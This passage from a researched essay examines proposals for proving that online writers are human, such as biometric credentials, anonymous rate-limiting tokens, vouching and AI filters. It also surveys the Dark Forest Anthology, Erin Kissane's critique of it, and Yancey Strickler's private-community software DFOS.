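Appleton's fourth proposal is for an institution to check people in person and give their accounts or websites a badge. She found this the least interesting of the five, and thought it open to abuse and "ultimately impractical". In the talk, she described a version in which the institution issues each person a cryptographic key, a secret code for signing whatever they publish. Anyone could then confirm that a verified human had signed it. But the signatures would link everything to that person's identity, which is bad for people who write anonymously or under a pseudonym.

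Appleton's example was Worldcoin, a project that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to found. Its device, the Orb, scans a person's eyes and creates a credential for use online. This is a form of proof of personhood, which ideally shows that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. The project, now called World, has gone further than Appleton's word "impractical" would suggest. In July 2026 it raised $52 million to expand its World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). In October it launched tools for banks and for checking AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). People in more than 150 countries can download the app, but they still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, 2026, *World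 Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). People who can't reach an Orb, or who refuse the eye scan, can't get this proof.

Even a perfect credential would prove only that a person is behind the account. Nigel, an imaginary author in Appleton's talk whose AI agent writes all his posts, would pass every check. The Genetic Guardians, her imaginary lobby with 1,000 fake influencers, would have more trouble because they would need 1,000 real people to have their eyes scanned.

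Cloudflare and the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox are developing a less intrusive approach called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, which they announced in June 2026 and plan to submit as a web standard, according to TechSpot. As Mozilla (2026) explains, bots now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep them out, faster and more reliably than people do. Sites have responded by demanding logins and email addresses, or by turning away visitors who hide their location. Mozilla's engineers argue that sites don't need to know who a visitor is, because bots do harm by acting on a scale no human could. Limiting how much each visitor can do would be enough, they say, provided that visitors can't easily create new identities to escape the limit.

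Under PACT, a site where someone has, for example, a paid subscription gives their browser a batch of anonymous tokens. When they visit another site, the browser trades a token for a credential containing a hidden counter. The new site can raise or lower the counter based on the visitor's behaviour, but it can see only whether they are within its limit, not their name or which site issued the token. A person's AI agent can carry the same credential, and the agent's behaviour then affects that person's counter.

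PACT therefore controls how much a visitor does without establishing whether the visitor is human, which was Appleton's question. Amazon similarly responded to the flood of generated guidebooks by limiting self-publishing authors to three books a day. Such limits would stop one bot from posting 10,000 comments. They would be less effective against the Genetic Guardians, whose agents each publish no more than a person could, although the lobby would have to pay for 1,000 subscriptions or phone numbers. Some companies will pay to operate at that scale, such as the startup Doublespeed, which has more than 1,000 phones for its AI influencers.

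The design also has drawbacks for ordinary visitors. People without tokens would face the same puzzles and logins as now. Mozilla concedes that if sites accept tokens from only a few issuers, those issuers could become gatekeepers. *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026), from the Chinese computing news site CBINEWS, adds that the tokens won't stop sites from tracking people in other ways, and that visitors may have to negotiate with publishers to have their software accepted. PACT is still a sketch, and Mozilla says it needs rigorous privacy and security analysis.

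### Meeting in person

Appleton's last proposal was to meet in person, over coffee or at conferences and pub nights. Better language models don't make this less reliable, but it has a drawback she called the "meatspace premium". Disabled people may be unable to travel, people in remote places have few others to meet, and those caring for small children or elderly relatives have little time. In the talk she added people who can't afford to move to expensive cities. These groups would find it harder to prove online that they are human, and the web would become less able to connect people whatever their circumstances. Appleton said she had no grand ideas for solving this.

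Chains of people who vouch for one another would reduce the number of in-person meetings needed. If Ana has met Ben and Ben has met Chen, Ana can accept on Ben's word that Chen is human. But if a lobbyist pays Ben to vouch for 50 accounts run by AI agents, Ana will accept those too, and the agents can then vouch for more. The network could require two people to vouch for each newcomer, which would stop Ben from doing this alone but would also exclude a housebound person whom only Ben visits. Honest mistakes also add up. If each person is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five links in a chain will be right only 77 per cent of the time.

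Private groups already do some of this informally, because members tend to know who invited whom.

### Leaving the judging to a model

Appleton also expected browsers or operating systems to include personal models that would help readers by identifying generated text "if possible", debunking claims, tracking down sources and suggesting things to read. She thought people would eventually find it absurd to browse the web without one filtering it, but warned that a badly designed filter would create a new kind of filter bubble.

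Hager and colleagues' benchmark suggests that such a filter could recognise AI better than the person using it. Given one chat with a human and one with an AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the human in 78 per cent of pairs and GPTZero, a commercial detector, in 89 per cent. The original human judges did so in 55 per cent. However, Claude's accuracy fell from 96 to 59 per cent when the AI was playing a character, so it was least useful against an AI set up to deceive. GPTZero remained accurate against these characters, but its accuracy dropped to 77 per cent when it had to classify chats one at a time, which is closer to what a browser would do. The chats also came from models older than the best automated judges. A filter that hid everything it suspected would hide some human writers without their knowledge.

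### Whether writers should take the test

Nicholas Ferrell, who runs the blog The New Leaf Journal, agrees with most of Appleton's advice but rejects the test. He argues that writers owe nobody proof that they are human, and that they can't control what strangers suspect any more than whether strangers enjoy their work. He thinks they should aim to produce "humane" writing, by humans and for humans. An article that a person stuffs with keywords for Google fails that standard too. He also warns that writing full of current memes may soon be unintelligible. Ferrell grants that Appleton was posing an interesting question and didn't mean that writers actually have to prove they are human.

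The best reply is that suspicion can hurt a writer even when it is wrong. Ferrell pays for his own site and can ignore an accusation, but someone selling a book or applying for a job may not be able to. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. About 4 per cent suggested that AI had written the book. The rate was 35 per cent for books about generative AI, though from only 37 reviews, and nearly 6 per cent for gardening books. Dibia argues that such suspicion affects sales and attaches to named authors even when it is wrong, but the study measured only reviews. Ferrell also expects that most readers won't suspect people who do their own writing. In Russell and colleagues' study, infrequent AI users wrongly labelled about half of the human articles as AI-generated, but unlike ordinary readers, they had to label every article.

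The evidence mostly supports Ferrell's view of what writers should do. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of documents in which one writer had seen a warning about AI detection. They picked the warned writer's document as the human one 54 per cent of the time, so whatever those writers did to sound human helped very little. Dibia found that reviewers who suspected AI also complained more than other critics about shallow content, and that some used "AI-generated" as an insult for generic writing. Careful, specific work should attract fewer such complaints, even if it doesn't prove that a human wrote it.

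Instead of badges, Ferrell proposes that writers vouch for one another through links, lists of favourite blogs, and webrings (groups of sites that link to each other in a loop). Unlike a pub night, this is open to people who can't leave home. But a thousand AI influencers can link to one another as easily as they can appear on one another's podcasts, so a link helps only when the reader already trusts the person who made it.

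## The Dark Forest Anthology, its authors and its critics

Groups whose members already know one another don't need most of the tests Appleton proposed. *The Dark Forest Anthology of the Internet*, the 2024 book that reprinted her essay on generative AI, is mainly about how such groups might live and organise online.

The book began when Strickler proposed that he and the other authors form a Dark Forest Collective and reissue together eight works that had grown out of his newsletter. He thought the subject had become more urgent since Elon Musk bought Twitter and many communities left for Mastodon and private chats. Metalabel lists the works as seven texts and a podcast recording. They are the 2019 pieces by Strickler, Rao and Appleton, a follow-up by Strickler, a 2021 essay by the critic Caroline Busta, a reply by Peter Limberg, a conversation among Busta, Limberg and Strickler, and Appleton's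 2023 essay.

Over the following year, the group kept five of the eight planned works and added six others. The 208-page book contains eleven pieces by eleven authors: Strickler, Rao, Appleton, Busta, Limberg, Rebecca Fox, Joshua Citarella, Leïth Benkhedda, Arthur Röing Baer, and two who use pseudonyms, GVN908 and Lil Internet.

The first edition came out on 20 February 2024, according to Strickler's *The Dark Forest Era with Joshua Citarella*. Its release also launched Metalabel's platform, where artists and writers can sell work alone or as a group. Strickler announced a print run of 1,000, with 777 copies for sale. Those sold out in a few days, according to Metalabel's page for the second printing, which added 1,111 copies on 17 April. The book still reached far fewer people than the hundreds of thousands who had read Strickler's essay online.

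By October 2025 the Collective was a private group chat of 15 writers and had published two more books, *Antimemetics* by Nadia Asparouhova and *A Sexual History of the Internet* by Mindy Seu. Strickler's *The Dark Forest and the Post-Individual* (2024) recounts a conversation in which Asparouhova described the dark forest as a new era, following one in which ambitious people competed for likes. People now wanted safety and context more than status, she said.

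### How groups hide, recognise each other and move

Busta's essay, *The internet didn't kill counterculture; you just won't find it on Instagram*, appeared in January 2021. In a passage quoted in HOLO's *Caroline Busta Parses Post-Platform Counterculture* (2021), she asks what punks or goths could still upset when the internet profits from its users' personal expression and political conflict. Even a rebellious post makes money for the platform. She concludes that a real counterculture has to "betray the platform", perhaps by giving up one's public online self. Near the end of her essay, she imagines "digital gangs in dark forests who hold secrets dear". This secrecy explains why a counterculture would be hard to see, but it also makes her claim hard to test, because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the counterculture is hiding or doesn't exist.

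Two years later, Busta and Lil Internet's *Holographic Media* (2023) explained how a hidden group could use public platforms without depending on them. It starts from "platform physics", the way a medium's design shapes what people make for it and how that spreads. For example, a monthly art magazine gave people time to form a view of an exhibition before they read the critic's review, while Twitter's retweet button rewards the first few reactions, before anyone has had time for a considered one. A group that works across several platforms is less bound by any one platform's rules. Its members talk as equals in private and post in public to attract others, and they may recognise one another by a pine tree or a frog emoji in a profile. Busta and Lil Internet argue that the community itself then becomes a medium, because its members see everything else through it.

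Such a group needs to know who belongs to it. Benkhedda's answer is "proof of vibes", which Limberg, in *The metalanguage of the internet* (2024), defines as a security mechanism. Members judge newcomers by how well they fit the group's mood and know its shared lore, which change so fast that they are hard for an outsider to fake. This resembles Appleton's advice to use in-group dialect, but it should work better in a closed group than on the open web. However, a real member who has been away for a month might fail the test.

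Röing Baer and GVN908 worry that the lack of links in the cozy web isolates communities, and that a group can lose its history when it changes platforms. They propose "moving castles", named after the Studio Ghibli film *Howl's Moving Castle*: communities with their own lore and economies that can move between platforms, or from private to public, and take everything with them. In *Moving Castles*, a page of notes on the essay, Zhao lists the design principles. Members share control, the community can move freely, others can reuse and adapt its parts, and it helps other communities become moving castles. The art and technology magazine HOLO found the case for portable communities convincing.

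Platforms have good reason to keep people from leaving. *We Need New Platforms to Tell New Stories* states Citarella's position in its title, and his related essay *The Platform Wars*, which Limberg quotes, explains the commercial pressure. The big platforms already offer nearly identical tools, such as subscriptions, live video and private chats. Citarella expects them to compete on culture in the short term and on network effects (the advantage of already having the most users) in the long term, until one becomes an American version of WeChat, the Chinese app for almost everything.

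Limberg and Fox's contribution, *Chapel Perilous*, is less of an argument. Limberg describes it as a figurative retelling of life in The Stoa, the online community he runs.

### Strickler's history of the group

The book closes with a historical case for joining groups. By Strickler's account in *The Post-Individual*, most people in the West once lived in clans that kept their power through marriages between cousins. Around the year 1000, the Catholic Church banned marriage between first cousins. People then had to look for partners outside the clan, and within roughly a century cities were growing fast and the first guilds and universities had appeared. A person alone could easily be robbed or shut out of a trade, so the first individuals used their freedom to choose which groups to join.

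Strickler thinks the internet has started this process again. People can take on as many identities as they like online, so the question "Who am I?" becomes "Who all am I?" But they also grow lonely and crave attention, and many look for a group to join. He expects group membership to replace follower counts as the measure of social standing.

The parallel is suggestive, but the historical evidence for it is thin. Strickler takes the history from two books, by Joseph Henrich and Larry Siedentop, and admits that neither quotes anyone who lived through the change, so his account of how the first individuals felt is guesswork. Universities appeared after the marriage ban, but that doesn't show the ban led to them. Strickler also says the modern half of the story is truest of "Very Online people" and much less true of people whose lives are rooted in a real-world community.

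### Where AI comes in

Appleton's 2023 essay is the piece about generative AI. Four of the others, the three from 2019 and Busta's, are older than ChatGPT. Busta and Lil Internet expect AI-enabled bots to multiply average content until people abandon the middle ground of social media. They recommend poetry, diagrams and collage, which they say AI does "not yet understand". Models can now interpret pictures and diagrams, so this advice has dated, as has Appleton's advice about slang. Strickler discusses AI briefly at the end of his essay. He thinks the notion of an individual mind "could become a relic of the past" because models combine the data of so many people.

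### The reviewer's complaint

Limberg thinks the authors are united in making a language for talking about the internet, and he provides a glossary of 13 terms. Hyperallergic's *How to Navigate Through the Wilderness of the Internet in 2024* (2024) treats that language as the book's main fault. The reviewer says the authors write for people as "chronically online" as they are, and that their jargon makes some of the texts "simply painful to read".

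The reviewer still found many of the ideas exciting, and called the essays by Citarella, Busta and Lil Internet the intellectual backbone of the book. Appleton's essay on AI also stood out, as did *Proof of Vibes*, a conversation between Benkhedda and Nathan Schneider, a scholar of media and governance. The reviewer thought these writers distrust large institutions because they have seen them from the inside, since all of them have or once had "big jobs".

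### Kissane's case against the metaphor

Erin Kissane's *Against the Dark Forest* treats who gets to retreat as a central question. The Browser's *Dark Puzzle* (2024) dates it to 29 November 2024. Kissane responds to the essays by Strickler and Appleton but does not discuss the anthology as a book.

She accepts much of what they describe. She thinks Strickler had noticed what researchers call context collapse, in which something said to one group reaches another that interprets it differently, sometimes with ruinous results. Private spaces make this less likely. She particularly admires Appleton's essay on generative AI, where she thinks Appleton describes the coming damage to the public web without hype and is frank about how few remedies there are.

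But she thinks the metaphor centres on the wrong people. The threats it describes, to reputation, peace of mind and productivity, are real but most affect professionals with an online persona to protect. Others have suffered the worst harm. Her main example is Myanmar, where the United Nations found that Facebook had contributed to ethnic cleansing. She also cites disclosures that Facebook devoted only 13 per cent of its moderation resources to the more than 90 per cent of its users outside the United States and Canada. Amnesty International found that Black women were 84 per cent more likely than white women to be sent abusive or problematic messages on Twitter. Appleton's example of a woman attacked for tweeting about coffee in her garden looks mild by comparison.

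Kissane also objects that the metaphor makes platform owners' decisions look like forces of nature. Executives at Facebook and Twitter chose designs that reward the loudest and most damaging behaviour, and chose to keep them after the harm was plain. Nobody in Liu's universe can regulate the hunters or vote them out, but governments can force these companies to change, and people can replace them. She argues that a few bad actors do so much damage because the platforms amplify them, so retreat is less reasonable than it would be if cruelty online were simply human nature.

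Kissane's most practical objection is that people who already have money, status and a strong network can leave the public internet, and may well feel better for it, but people starting out still need it to find readers, customers or colleagues. She asks whether these newcomers should "just hack their way through that forest", which is now more dangerous than it was when the established people came through. She adds that everyone loses something when strangers can no longer find one another to organise in an emergency.

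Kissane wants people with the skills to build networks to create better public ones. She imagines many connected places, some of them sheltered, each with its own local rules, and doubts that any single company could govern a global platform. She also doesn't assume that decentralised copies of Twitter or Facebook would be good. Her essay explains why such places are needed better than it explains who would pay for them.

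### Retreat and civic duty

Kissane is a little unfair to Strickler if she means that he was content with retreat. In October 2025, Strickler pointed out that he had worried in his 2019 essay that extreme voices would fill the public spaces other people left. In a June 2026 talk at the Sónar festival in Barcelona, he said "We should not let go of our public space" and warned his listeners against becoming "digital homesteaders".

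In the same talk, though, he said that the public internet was "cooked" and belonged to the past, while the private internet was the future. He hoped that private groups would protect new cultures until they were ready to spread. Apart from urging people to take part, he did not have the kind of plan for the public space that Kissane was asking for.

Strickler concedes part of Kissane's case about who can get in. In *The economics of dark forest spaces*, he compares private groups to the physical world, "where not everyone is invited to everything". He uses figures from Citarella's community, Do Not Research, to show that a few people contribute while most watch. It has 33,000 Instagram followers, 15,000 newsletter subscribers, 3,000 Discord members and 300 writers. These figures also suggest that a thriving private group needs a much larger public audience to recruit from, which supports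 Kissane's view that a newcomer can't skip the public web.

Strickler gives Kissane a better answer in his October 2025 post, which draws on the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott studied how dominated people perform obedience in public and speak freely out of their rulers' sight, in what he called the "hidden transcript". On this account, people with little power have long relied on hiding. Strickler also describes a 2025 exhibition at Wesleyan University about how Black people "may gain agency through concealment", and acknowledges that, as a white man, he was used to a safety others never had. Kissane's objection still holds for people who have no group to hide with.

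### From hiding to being harvested

Strickler's October 2025 post also combined his theory with the dead internet theory, an idea he credits to the trend forecaster Sean Monahan. In this view, the internet is "dying on the outside but growing on the inside", as bots fill the public spaces and people move their conversations into private ones. His claim that bots now post more than people is true, at best, only of new articles. He cites a decline in people's social media posting as evidence of the move into private spaces, but gives no figures.

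In March 2026 a programmer's essay on what he called the cognitive dark forest gave people another reason to hide. He argued that developers used to share ideas freely because building them was the hard part. Now that AI can write much of the code, a large company can copy a small one's invention within days. AI companies can also learn what people want to build by seeing where thousands of prompts cluster, without spying on anyone. Anything original that people publish to resist this becomes training data and improves the models, which he admitted was true of his own warning. Unlike in Liu's forest, where the danger comes from other civilisations, the danger here comes from the forest itself.

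He gave no example of an AI company finding a product by studying prompts, so that part is conjecture. The worry about published work has a firmer basis, since companies did train language models on text that people had put on the web for other reasons. Appleton feared that machine-generated text would bury human writing. On this view, models also train on that writing, and people who expect this may stop publishing.

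### The Dark Forest Operating System

Strickler's own response is a product, the Dark Forest Operating System (DFOS), whose first public beta he announced in May 2026, seven years after his essay. It gives a group a shared desktop with a chat, private posts, files and a common treasury. More than 50 spaces opened with the launch, and he said hundreds more were active but had chosen to stay out of sight. Testing had begun on a small scale. Metalabel's *Why we need the dark forest* reports that more than 2,000 people sent about 12,000 chat messages in the first five weeks of testing, or about six each.

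Everything in DFOS is private by default, and Google doesn't index it. Strickler presents this as protection in "a world where everything is training data". Its underlying protocol ties a person's identity to cryptographic keys they control, so they can take their posts with them if they leave. Strickler explains that when someone publishes a post, the system makes public a proof that they wrote it but keeps the post private. This design provides some of what Röing Baer and GVN908 wanted from a moving castle.

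Keeping a space out of search stops crawlers from collecting its contents, but any member can still paste a conversation into a chatbot. A group that uses a commercial AI model to write or plan also sends its ideas to the company that runs the model, as the programmer warned. Like the signing keys Appleton considered, the proof of authorship can't show whether a machine wrote the post.

Strickler is now selling a remedy, DFOS, for the problem he named. It has no advertising and relies on its members for support. "We grow when you grow," Strickler writes, and DFOS will presumably grow faster if more people believe that the public web is finished. A June update, described in Metalabel's *Life in the forest*, expanded its features for handling money. He and Citarella also announced a book for autumn 2026, *The Dark Forest Era*, about what comes after social media. Strickler set out the diagnosis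 years before he had any software to sell, so he can't have invented it to promote DFOS. His recent claims about the death of the public internet deserve more caution, particularly as he told the Sónar audience that whatever he posts publicly is in effect an advertisement for his work.

DFOS takes up Kissane's point that people can redesign the places where they meet online, but applies it to the burrows. Rao, whose essay gave the burrows their name, doubts that better burrows will be enough. In his AI-assisted essay on the dead forest, he argues that a new public medium can't just connect today's private groups. It would need "anti-cozy properties" that keep bringing strangers together without subjecting them to algorithms or culture wars. A group can make its DFOS space visible, which helps people who are already looking for it, but the system is mainly meant to protect groups that have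 already formed.
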